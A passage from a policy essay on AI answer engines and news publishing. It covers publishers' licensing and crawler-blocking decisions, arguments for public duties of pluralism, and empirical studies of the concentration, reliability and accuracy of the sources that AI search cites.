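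Publishers' mistrust grew out of earlier dealings with technology companies. Google promised publishers $1 billion in 2020 and Facebook promised the same in 2021, but Facebook chose not to renew its news deals in 2022. One executive compared building an audience on other companies' sites to improving a rented home before "the landlord evicted us". Publishers used to give platforms access to their journalism in exchange for readers. Several interviewees said answer engines break this bargain because a summary gives readers what they came for without sending them to the publisher's site.

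Some saw an opening in AI companies' need for news. When Facebook blocked news in Australia in 2021, its head of public affairs could say that the company neither took news nor asked for it. AI companies do take it, and they need more of it every day. A representative of one told the Tow Center that there was "no world" in which the company succeeded and publishers didn't. That may be true, but each AI company would be better off if its rivals paid for the journalism they all use, so each is tempted to free ride, and goodwill is unlikely to prevent it.

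Publishers disagreed most about licensing deals. One executive, who could use a million dollars for journalism, thought the money might be "free" if a paper gave up only its brand association. A digital editor called the rush of deals "a really scary moment for journalism". Several people welcomed the precedent that news is worth paying for, whatever they thought of the terms. A former platform executive said it was obvious to most people that these were "no-sue deals", meant to keep publishers from suing.

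They also disagreed about blocking. The head of AI at a chain of local papers wanted to block access to everything, especially archives going back hundreds of years, and have the chain build its own search product. The chief executive of a nonprofit newsroom had instead signed a revenue-sharing deal, expecting hardly any revenue but wanting people to still find the newsroom's reporting if they moved to AI search.

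Much of this disagreement stems from differences in how newsrooms are funded. An executive at one digital outlet estimated that a steep fall in visits from Google would cost it 5% or 6% of revenue. At the local chain, one title got about 55% of its traffic from Google and others as much as 70%. An executive at a nonprofit that measures success by impact could imagine accepting no visits at all, provided the organisation could track who its work reached. Losing all visits would ruin a paper funded by advertising. A rule that assumes all publishers have the same interest will therefore suit some of them badly.

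### Newsrooms copy too, and other objections

The Millbrook answer drew on an agency story that was itself a rewrite of the *Courier*. Such rewriting is normal in news. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019) traced how stories spread among French news sites in 2013. A quarter of the stories appeared on another site in under four minutes, and only 33% of the online content was original. Cagé and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that outlets hardly ever named the outlet they had copied. Publishers complain that AI companies take their facts without credit, but news outlets commonly do the same to each other.

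But Cagé and colleagues also found that readers partly switch to the outlet that produced the original, which restores some of the reward for breaking a story. That depends on readers learning who had the story first and going there, and an answer that omits the *Courier* makes both less likely. Newsrooms also copy each other, so the agency that rewrites the *Courier*'s story will have its own scoops copied later, while an answer engine's company usually has no reporters to copy. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't excuse websites that only rewrite other people's news. Publishers who want credit from AI companies would have a stronger case if they credited each other.

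Another worry is that payment will go to the wrong newsrooms. An interviewee whose outlet had a deal gave the Tow Center the example of a paper in Paducah, Kentucky, the only one covering four counties. An engine asked about the area would have to rely on it, but the paper would probably get no money "because they don't have Sam Altman's email address" (Altman runs OpenAI). The head of a local nonprofit expected most of the money to go to large, established publishers, whose long archives are more useful for training.

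This is a strong objection to private deals but a weaker one to payment itself. One former platform executive suggested a tax or a share of profits paid into a common pool. The pool would still need a formula, and the obvious ones also favour big organisations. Another former executive, for example, described paying publishers according to newsroom headcount and online audience. The incentive argument implies that money should go to reporting nobody else would do, such as the *Courier*'s, but that is far harder to count than staff or clicks.

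Former platform executives complained instead that publishers never admitted how much they gained from links. One said publishers employ whole departments to win visits from search because those visits are valuable. Another recalled that publishers demanding money would not reveal what they earned from the traffic. The head of an AI startup, who once worked at a platform, said that being asked to pay for linking to a site, on top of sending it visitors, "felt very much like extortion".

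Some publishers partly agree. An executive at a large newspaper that had turned down several AI companies told the Tow Center that the paper did not want to become a mere supplier and preferred to keep its direct relationship with readers. A visitor may subscribe and come back for years, so a link that people follow could well be worth more to the *Courier* than a small fee that ends with the contract. But this argument applies to search engines as they used to work, when publishers allowed access and got visits in return. If the resident reads the answer without clicking on anything, the *Courier* has given access and got nothing back, and by the former executives' own reasoning it has a claim to something in place of the visit.

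## The view that an answer engine has duties to the public

Suppose the resident and the *Courier* both get what they want. She learns that the bridge will reopen in March, and the paper collects a fee under a contract that lets the engine's company shorten the paper's stories however it likes. The answer still leaves out the five-month delay, and neither objects. But Millbrook elects its council in the spring, and many voters who asked the same question don't know that the council sat on the inspection report.

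On the public view, the company owes those voters something that the reader and the publisher can't sign away. Building codes impose a similar duty. A buyer and a builder can't agree to leave out the fire wall, because a fire would spread to the neighbours. Missing news can also harm people other than the reader. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so each resident loses almost nothing by not knowing about the delay and has little reason to ask for more. But if 1,000 residents don't know about it in a town where 300 votes decided the last election, the town may lose a good deal.

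The argument that an answer engine has duties to the public depends on how many people get their news from one. According to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), a fifth of British adults now use AI for this to some extent. But the same research found that adults see about 12 news sources a month on average, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news* (2026). An answer engine is therefore rarely anyone's only source of news, and it would be a mistake to regulate one as if it were. This is less reassuring for local news, since 12 national sources could all ignore the same town.

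### From newspaper membership to platforms

In 1945 the AP was before the US Supreme Court again, this time as the defendant in a government antitrust suit. More than 1,200 newspapers now belonged to it, and its by-laws still let members keep out their competitors, which Brandeis had complained about in 1918. The AP's side invoked the freedom of the press, but Justice Hugo Black thought it would be strange if that freedom left the government "without power to protect that freedom", according to a case summary from MTSU, a university in Tennessee. He wrote that the First Amendment assumes the public needs the widest possible spread of information from "diverse and antagonistic sources".

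Theories of media pluralism, which hold that a democracy needs many independent sources of news, usually start from *Associated Press v. United States*. The Court struck down a barrier to entry and did not tell any editor what to print, so the decision supports a narrower rule than people sometimes draw from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes how the case set two ideas of press freedom against each other. One protected dominant newspapers from the government, and the other protected readers and smaller papers from dominant newspapers. The decision would help the *Courier* if a big publisher's contract required an answer engine to leave out smaller rivals, but it gives much less support to a rule that every answer must contain several viewpoints.

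Philip Napoli, an American scholar of media policy, wanted to go further. In an essay for a London School of Economics blog, he observed that search and social media companies called themselves technology companies, which helped them avoid the responsibilities of media companies. He argued that the public-interest thinking they did accept was "restrictive", since it listed things a platform must not do, and "individualist", since it left each user responsible for becoming informed. Broadcasters had also been required to do certain things, such as carry a set amount of news or locally made programmes. Napoli suggested basing new duties on the old principles of plurality, diversity and localism. According to the Social Science Research Council, his later book on social media diagnosed a market failure in the "algorithmic marketplace of ideas". A reviewer quoted on De Gruyter Brill's web page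 for the book takes him to mean that competition policy alone can't repair that failure.

Most promises AI companies make today would count as restrictive and individualist in Napoli's terms, including OpenAI's pledges not to steer users and not to run ads near politics. Those pledges would not oblige OpenAI to mention the delay.

Existing pluralism rules don't cover that omission either. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, points out that licence caps and merger reviews apply to media owners, while no media regulator holds AI systems to account, even though AI citations are more concentrated than traffic to news sites.

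### Elections and local news

What a public duty would require is easiest to specify for elections. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, propose that a model explaining party positions should represent the evidence accurately, avoid praising or condemning, express only as much certainty as the evidence allows, and do so equally well for every party. They gave three models official party statements from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then altered the evidence. In the German test, the models averaged 97% with clear evidence but 80% when passages contradicted each other. The models also toned down the parties' rhetoric, which could make a harsh party look milder than it is. Some failures depended on the party's name or the language of the answer, which a voter couldn't detect from a single reply.

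Judging fairness between parties also requires a standard of comparison. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) compared how often parties appeared in results before the 2024 European elections with their standing in polls, past votes and media coverage. Search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these measures would predict. Language models were more balanced, though they still mentioned far-right and Green parties somewhat more than expected. The choice of standard matters because a new, rising party would deserve little attention based on its past votes but much more based on its polls.

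For local reporting, the concern is that public bodies end up reporting on themselves. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, describes a test in which Searchable, a search-visibility company, put 30,000 prompts about 100 British towns and cities to five AI products. On crime questions, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers. Police are often the best source for what happened last night, but a poor source on whether they handled it well. The same is true of the Millbrook council and its "essential maintenance". Searchable has a commercial interest in publishers worrying about this, so the exact figure needs caution.

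Minority reporting has the same weakness to a greater degree. A report that matters a great deal to a few hundred people will rarely be the page that best answers other people's questions.

### One question, several ideas of democracy

"Diversity" can mean several goals, which becomes clear when someone has to write the answer. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) examines what software that selects news should do under different theories of democracy. The paper covers recommendation systems run by news organisations, but its distinctions also apply to answer engines.

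Suppose Millbrook will vote on the bridge, and the resident asks, "Should we repair it or replace it?" The council and most residents want a new bridge. Shopkeepers want a repair because it would be faster. A new bridge would displace forty families from a trailer park beside the approach road, and neither campaign talks about them.

In what Helberger calls a liberal democracy, citizens mainly need to choose their representatives and are otherwise free to read what they like. The liberal answer gives the costs and the main positions, perhaps with more space for the popular one, and lets the resident decide whether to continue, without nudging her. Liberals also expect the media to act as a "burglar alarm" that warns people of acute problems, so even this answer might well mention the delay in acting on the cracks.

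Under participatory theories, citizens should do more. The answer would therefore cover every significant interest in town, explain the background and tell the person asking when she can speak at a council meeting. It could use a livelier tone, since the aim is to get her involved.

Deliberative theories centre on the exchange of reasons. A deliberative answer would give repair and replacement equal space, regardless of their popularity, in a calm tone. If the engine's memory showed that she already favoured repair, it might begin with the best argument for replacement. A critical answer would start with the trailer park, because the families there have the most to lose and the least chance of being heard. Helberger only sketches the critical type and doubts that ordinary market conditions would produce it. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* would add agonism, a strand of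 theory that treats conflict as a lasting part of politics. An agonist answer might say plainly that some people will win and others will lose, instead of looking for common ground.

All these answers could be accurate. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard", so a law that only required "diverse" answers would leave the hardest choice to whoever enforced it. The deliberative answer also has the drawback that the company must know what the resident believes before it can challenge her.

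Current models seem more likely to use such knowledge the other way. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and changed only one short note about the user. A note that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. When the note described someone who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, citations of an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. Much of this rise came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such an article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited one. A liberal could accept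 the favoring of a preferred publisher as respect for the reader's taste. The rise in citations of misinformation is hard to defend under any of the theories, although citing an article doesn't always mean endorsing it. Hagar used an open test system, so the effects in commercial products may differ in size.

### No front page to inspect

If the *Courier* prints a misleading front page, its critics can all quote the same text, and a correction reaches roughly the same readers. An answer engine has no such shared text, because its answer can change each time someone asks. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by repeating 200 questions that call for a list. Two answers to the same question from the same engine named a different first item 32% of the time, and switching engines changed the answers more than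 asking again did. These weren't news questions, and nobody was logged in, so memory played no part. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared the sources returned for the same queries two months apart and found that the two sets had 18% of their pages in common for AI Overviews, against 45% for Google's ordinary results. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared systems on 11,000 real queries and found that they differed in framing as well as sources.

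*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, calls an answer "one draw from a distribution", which changes what counts as evidence of a fault. Suppose an engine randomly omits a bridge delay from one answer in five. An inspector who asks three times has a 51% chance of seeing the delay mentioned every time and finding no fault. If 5,000 residents ask once each, about 1,000 will get an answer that leaves it out. Either side could also exploit this randomness. A councillor could ask twenty times and publish only the worst answer, and the company could truthfully reply that it can't reproduce it.

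Inspecting an answer engine therefore means measuring how often it leaves something out, for which questions and which users. Outsiders can estimate this for anonymous users by asking many times. They can't do it for real people with months of stored memories, who may not know what the company has stored either. Corrections are difficult for a similar reason, because only the company could know who read a faulty answer. It can improve later answers, but people who read the earlier ones have no reason to come back.

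### Who decides what is balanced

A duty of diversity requires someone to judge what counts as balance. Britain already faces a version of this problem. *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on proposals there to make "trustworthy" news publishers easier to find on social and video platforms. Someone has to decide which publishers qualify, and criteria written with national broadcasters in mind could easily exclude a paper like the *Courier*. Researchers have to make such judgements too. Hagar used a ratings company's labels to sort publishers into left, centre and right, but that scale would be useless for judging whether coverage of a dispute about a bridge was balanced.

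Supporters of the public view reply that the company already acts as judge and doesn't have to explain itself. That is true, but a company's bad judgement affects its own users, who can leave, whereas a regulator's would affect every engine.

The engine's duties to the public may also conflict with the wishes of the reader, who asked when the bridge would reopen and may not want an answer meant to improve her. Helberger acknowledges that the line between informing, educating and manipulating is a fine one. The engine can avoid much of this conflict by answering the question first and adding one clause about the delay. The conflict remains for the critical answer, which sets the reader's priorities for her. The 12 sources a month are also relevant here, because a varied news diet doesn't require variety in every answer.

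The danger from governments is more serious. A council that dislikes an answer about its delay will call it unbalanced, and a legal duty of balance would let the council file a complaint. Both sides of this argument have already used Black's sentence. A federal appeals court quoted it in *NetChoice v. Paxton* in 2022, according to Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, a record of later citations. That court upheld a Texas law against removing social media posts for their viewpoint, and the Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2024. Elsewhere the state is itself a large publisher. Carragher found that when people in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic, mainly because of Russia and China. A rule favouring "official" or "national" sources would lead AI systems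 to cite state-controlled outlets even more.

These objections have shifted the case towards duties of process, which govern how a company works, not what its answers say. The company might have to publish how it selects sources, keep records of answers, tell users when a stored memory affected an answer, and let independent researchers run repeated tests. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* suggests that a system could also signal when the evidence behind an answer changes a lot between runs, but says it is unclear how people would interpret the signal. European law already requires some assessment of election risks, but Peters and colleagues say no standard audit exists.

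Process duties still require judgement. An auditor who counts how often answers omit the delay has already decided that the delay matters, but that choice is public, and another auditor can count something else. On the evidence so far, process duties are the best-supported part of the view that answer engines have duties to the public, along with a narrow duty of accuracy and equal treatment in elections, where party positions and voting dates can be checked. Disclosure doesn't fund reporting, so it doesn't address the survival of local papers.

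People who hold the three views agree on more than their arguments suggest, and several of their disagreements turn on facts.

| Matter | Where the views stand | Factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and credit | All want both, for different reasons | How often do answers misstate a report or fail to name the outlet? |
| Hidden payment and pressure | All object | Do owners, deals or governments change what people see? |
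| Choice of sources | Reader: the clearest; newsroom: the original; public: a range | Are the sources narrower or less reliable than those of search? |
| Answers that replace visits | Reader: a convenience; newsroom: a loss; public: a harm if reporting shrinks | How many visits do publishers lose because of AI answers? |
| Refusal and payment | Reader: fears gaps; newsroom: wants both; public: wants reporting funded and news available | Do blocking, contracts and payment laws give publishers bargaining power? |
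| Outside inspection | Reader and newsroom: useful; public: essential | Can audits and complaints find faults and get them fixed? |

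## Whether the sources are narrower or less reliable than those of search

An answer engine that took all its news from Reuters would be narrow but reliable, and one that picked a different blog every time would be broad but unreliable. Critics of AI search often make both complaints, but the evidence on each is different. It also matters whether researchers count the links in an answer or the visits those links bring.

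*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) uses monthly estimates of visits to 8,082 news and media sites between January 2022 and December 2025. The estimates, from the web analytics company Semrush, distinguish visits that came through ordinary search from those that came through ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude or xAI's Grok. The list of sites comes from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates publishers for accuracy and political slant, and includes academic journals and foundations as well as newspapers.

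### How many outlets share the visits

To measure concentration, Zhou and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each outlet's share of visits, multiplied by 10,000. If an answer engine sends people to only four outlets and each gets a quarter of the visits, each square is 0.0625, the squares add up to 0.25, and the index is 2,500. If one outlet gets 70% and the other three get 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and the index is 5,200, of which the largest outlet contributes 4,900.

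Carragher notes that dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same figure. That number is four in the first case and 1.9 in the second, so an engine that links to four outlets can be about as concentrated as one that splits its visits evenly between two.

In 2025, the first year with data for all five AI products, ordinary search had a concentration index of 57, equivalent to about 175 equal-sized outlets. The AI products ranged from 166 for Grok, or about 60 outlets, to 475 for Perplexity, or about 21. Perplexity's index rose from roughly 260 when it entered the data in December 2022 to roughly 590 at the end of 2025, equivalent to a fall from 38 outlets to 17.

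Visitors from AI products went to more reliable sites on average than visitors from search. Media Bias/Fact Check scores factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). The visit-weighted average was 2.50 for search and ranged from 1.68 for Perplexity to 2.18 for Grok. Part of this difference probably arose because AI products sent a larger share of visitors to sources such as academic journals, which can improve the average even if the newspapers visited are no more reliable. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of visits from AI products, against 1.7% from search, and organisations and foundations also received larger shares. Newspapers received 6% to 13% of visits from AI products, against 23.6% from search.

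Average political slant hardly differed between search and the AI products. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), search averaged −0.43 and four of the AI products were within 0.05 of that. Claude averaged −0.72, which is further left but still a small difference on this scale. The share of visits going to centrist sites differed more. Sites that Media Bias/Fact Check places in the centre received 53% to 66% of the visits from AI products but only 31.2% of those from search. Search's average is still close to the centre because its visits to left-leaning and right-leaning sites partly cancel out.

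All of this evidence concerns where people went, which depends on what they asked and which links they chose, as well as which links they saw. If an answer about the Millbrook bridge cites the *Courier* and the national site, and most readers click the national site because they recognise its name, the *Courier* gets few visits despite being cited. The index can't separate the effect of that habit from the effect of the choices Perplexity's software made. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, warns that citations are also an incomplete record of what a system retrieved, since it may visit pages it never cites.

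### What happens when publishers block crawlers

Zhou and colleagues also used web archives to reconstruct which crawlers each site blocked each month. They counted blocks that covered search or page visits made for a user, but not those that covered only training. Of the sites, 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT at some point by December 2025 and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 Grok. Gemini's total was 2,871, nearly all through Google-Extended, the setting for training and grounding outside Google Search.

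The sites that block are mostly the ones a reader would miss. Newspapers make up 26% of the list but 47% to 96% of the sites that block, depending on the product. Sites rated highly for factual reporting make up 54.5% of the list but 85% to 97% of the sites that block. Sites in the smallest fifth by search traffic hardly ever block.

To measure how blocking affected the available sources, Zhou and colleagues recalculated their measures using only the sites that had not blocked each product, weighted by 2022 search traffic so that only availability could change the result. The pools open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable and more right-leaning. Gemini's pool became more concentrated but otherwise changed little. This is awkward for publishers who claim control as a right, because each reliable paper that blocks a product leaves its users with a slightly worse pool of sources.

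Blocking a crawler also hurts the publisher. Sites that blocked Perplexity's crawler lost 46% to 48% of their visits from Perplexity, relative to sites that didn't. Visits to the two groups had moved in parallel before the block, which makes it more likely that the block caused the loss. Perplexity supplies only a small part of most sites' traffic, so the loss in total visits is much smaller. The blockers still kept about half of their visits from Perplexity, which suggests that blocking doesn't remove a site from its answers altogether.

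The lost visits went mainly to other large sites. When the share of similar-sized sites that blocked Perplexity rose by ten percentage points, a site's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. Visits rose by 17% when the same increase in blocking occurred among sites with similar factual ratings, and by only 4% when it occurred among sites with similar politics. The largest fifth of sites gained most, and the smallest two-fifths gained almost nothing. So the *Courier* is unlikely to gain the readers of a big paper that blocks Perplexity.

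The 52% may be too high. Large publishers blocked most often, and if Perplexity's visits to large sites were growing faster during the same months for some other reason, the method would count that growth as displaced traffic. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with the sites' sizes, ratings and politics shuffled at random, and the effects disappeared. But shuffling the sizes would also have hidden a trend specific to large sites, so the test doesn't rule this out.

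Blocking does not explain most of Perplexity's concentration either. The pool of sites open to it became only modestly more concentrated, while its actual visits became far more so. The main cause must be how Perplexity chooses sources or what its users ask and click.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini returned for 11,500 queries in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Reuters, that Search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, so Gemini left them out as Google had promised. AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that blocked Google-Extended, even though the setting does not cover them. The study controlled for a site's popularity and subject,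 but sites that block may differ in other ways, such as having paywalls, and the data can't show whether Google's systems took the block into account.

### What the answers cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) looked at citations instead of visits. Its data came from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which only 9% were to news outlets.

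OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Their 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the total, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. On the concentration index, OpenAI's news citations score about 800, equivalent to some 12 outlets cited equally often. Perplexity's score no more than about 110, equivalent to at least 90 outlets. Perplexity spread its news citations widely, yet it had the most concentrated visits of the five products that Zhou and colleagues compared. The two datasets cover different periods and different kinds of site, but the gap is large enough that inferring visits from citations, or the reverse, is risky.

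Yang used a different measure, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations to 1 when one outlet gets them all. OpenAI scored 0.83, Perplexity 0.77 and Google 0.69. Perplexity scored higher than Google, even though its top 20 outlets took a smaller share of citations, because it cited 1,430 outlets to Google's 881, many of them only once or twice. An engine that cites the *Courier* once can therefore score as more unequal than one that never cites it. The number of equal-sized outlets is a better measure of how small papers fare.

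Between 89.7% and 96.2% of the news citations went to outlets with high quality ratings, and OpenAI's models had the highest share. Yang measured political leaning by which party's registered voters shared an outlet's links on Twitter. Most citations went to outlets near the centre, 14.5% to 26.3% to outlets on the left, and at most 1.2% to outlets on the right. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets affected which answer people chose, though people tended to prefer longer answers. This is a problem for the view that an answer engine should simply give people what they find relevant, because a company that learns from such choices has no reason to cite better outlets.

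Yang did not run the same questions through ordinary search, so the study can't show whether these systems draw on a narrower range of sources. Every evening for a week in May 2025, Minici and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the latest news on 24 topics, from the Gaza war to rising sea levels, and searched Google News for the same topics. Over the week, Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic. GPT-4o-mini showed 11.1, Claude 13.1 and Gemini 15.2, though Gemini's difference from Google News could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-mini drew on its outlets significantly less evenly than Google News.

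All three models gave the New York Times and the Guardian less prominence than Google News did. Claude used official and campaigning bodies, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, as sources more often. These are poor substitutes for reporters when the story is about their own actions. On Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, GPT-4o-mini's sources were more factual than those of Google News, and Claude's were slightly less so. All three models did better than Google News on a second list, maintained by Wikipedia's editors. GPT-4o-mini ranked 68 outlets with public OpenAI partnerships higher than the other systems did and gave them more space. The contracts may explain that, or OpenAI may have signed deals with the kind of outlet its model would have favoured anyway.

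Minici and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o-mini showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. This can be consistent with Yang, who found few right-leaning sources anywhere, because Yang measured distance from the middle of American politics rather than from Google News. If Google News leans left, a model's sources can be to the right of Google News and still be left of center.

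Minici and colleagues found that telling the models the reader was rich or poor, old or young, left-wing or right-wing made no significant difference to their citations. Hagar's later experiment did shift the citations, but it used notes that named a favourite publisher, which is a much stronger hint. Minici and colleagues did not test local news, where narrowing might matter most, and the companies have since replaced all three models.

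Carragher instead compared citations with the total traffic that outlets receive. News citations from seven AI systems were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as that traffic, or 1.11 to 1.79 times when outlets with the same owner were counted as one. The increase was greatest in countries where many owners share the market, which have the most variety to lose. Carragher estimates that if AI Overviews handled all of Google's ordinary search traffic, concentration in the United States would rise several times as much as it does after closely regulated media mergers. This estimate assumes that visits would be distributed in the same way as citations, and Perplexity's figures suggest they may not be.

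Google's AI Overviews look less narrow than the chatbots. Grossman and colleagues found that the 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8% of the results in ordinary search, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those in Gemini. The gap between search and AI Overviews was larger for the top-listed source, which was one of these sites in 52.7% of searches and 40.0% of overviews. AI Overviews cited government and educational institutions less often than search did, and Google's own sites, such as YouTube, more often. The greater use of Google's own sites deserves scrutiny under Grimmelmann's honesty test.

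Google Search and its overviews returned mostly different pages. On average, only 18% of the pages that either returned for a query appeared in both. A different selection isn't necessarily worse. When Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on a sample of 100 queries, the two ordinary search engines overlapped even less.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different kinds of questions. When people ask a chatbot specifically for news, the evidence suggests that it draws on fewer outlets than a news aggregator would show. When they ask Google a general question, the overview seems to draw on at least as many little-known sites as the list below it. But most of the 11,500 queries were not about news, and citing little-known sites on other topics does not help the *Courier*.

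### Two opposite findings on reliability

In *The Rise of AI Search* (February 2026), Aral, Li and Zuo reported that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary Google results. They also found fewer left-leaning sources, fewer links to less popular sites and less variety in the text. Three months later, Xu and colleagues reported the opposite on credibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sources in overviews averaged 0.732, while the other links on the same pages averaged 0.645. The overview sources scored significantly higher in 14 of 19 subject areas and significantly lower in none.

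| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 11,372 from existing collections, mostly general questions | 55,393 trending searches, about half on sport |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Location | 243 countries | One place in the United States |
| Credibility scale | Two groups: high, and medium or low | A continuous score |
| Overview sources with a rating | 18.7% | 60.5% |

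The queries differ greatly. Nearly nine in ten of Aral and colleagues' queries came from three collections of questions people had put to Google, Bing and the website Quora, and their list of topics has no category for current affairs. Trending searches are often about that day's events, and established newsrooms have fresh reports on those, which could raise the quality of the overviews' sources. But Xu and colleagues found the advantage in science and health as well as in politics and sport, so subject matter alone probably doesn't account for the reversal.

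Google may also have improved its selection over the winter, but comparing the two studies can't test this because they used different queries and scales. In December 2025, between those studies, Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress and each runner-up was known for. Media Bias/Fact Check rated 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search as medium or low in credibility, 11.4% of those in overviews and 15.0% of those in Gemini, though about half of all the sources had no rating. On that evidence, the overviews were barely worse than search, and Gemini was somewhat worse.

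Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scale. Aral and colleagues merged medium and low credibility into one group, which erases the differences within it. This can reverse a result. Suppose search shows two sites that score 0.95 and 0.15, and an overview shows two that both score 0.60. The overview has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. But if "high" starts at 0.70, both of the overview's sources fall into the merged group and only one of the search results does.

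The definition of a search result may matter even more. Xu and colleagues compared each overview with everything else they captured on the first page, about 41 links, while Grossman and colleagues collected an average of fewer than nine ordinary results per query. In Xu and colleagues' study, 41.4% of the other links led to social media, video and forum sites such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14.2% of the overviews' sources. They say this partly explains the difference in credibility. It probably also explains why they found the overviews less concentrated, with the top five sites accounting for 20.0% of the overviews' citations and 39.1% of the other links. Citing fewer Facebook posts makes an overview better for the reader, but it doesn't show that Google picks better newspapers for its overviews than for its ordinary results.

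Aral and colleagues had credibility ratings for only about a fifth of the sites on each side of their comparison, and the unrated sites could shift the result in either direction. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that overviews rely on either worse or better sources than search.

### How often an overview appears

The harm or benefit also depends on how often people see an overview. Aral and colleagues got one for 67% of their queries in the United States in 2025, and Grossman and colleagues for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches, but Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7%. Trending searches account for most of the difference. Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 8.1% of trending searches, and for 4.8% of those that had started trending within the past five days. People looking up breaking news on Google therefore still mostly get links.

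Whether Google shows an overview depends on the phrasing of a search as well as its timing. Xu and colleagues found that 84.3% of searches beginning with "how" and 73.4% of those beginning with "why" produced an overview, compared with 39.8% for "did". Longer searches triggered more overviews even when they weren't questions. By subject, the rate ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies. The rate for politics was 7.5%, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but for health it was 26.6%. Google can also change how often overviews appear without announcing it. Aral and colleagues found that overviews answered about 1% of their searches about Covid in 2024 and 66% in 2025.

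### What a credible source does not guarantee

Publishers earn advertising money from a citation only when someone follows it. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited. Google's own search ads appeared on 2.16% of the results pages with an overview, and in 0.51% of cases above it. Xu and colleagues see an imbalance, since Google can keep its advertising while publishers lose visits. This is plausible, but they did not measure lost visits. Few advertisers bid on searches about a moon mission or last night's game, so the ad figures can't show how much Google earns where advertising matters most, such as on searches by people about to buy something.

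A credible source doesn't guarantee an accurate answer either. Xu and colleagues used another AI model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and check each one against the text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. One overview described the crewed Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, though according to its own source the spacecraft would only loop around it.

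The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The software didn't read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. But the test checks only what an overview includes, so an answer that left out Millbrook's five-month delay could still get a perfect score.

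Source credibility was almost unrelated to the share of supported claims, with a correlation of about 0.045, where 1 is a perfect match. An overview could cite the *Courier*'s own story and still get the cause of the closure wrong.

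## Whether answers stay faithful to the reporting and say whose it is

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in AI Overviews were unsupported. They checked each claim separately, which can't show whether an answer as a whole would mislead readers. A person who knows the story has to judge that.

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised 271 journalists to assess AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trip the assistants up. The journalists rated 2,709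 answers, plus 353 answers to extra questions of local interest, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

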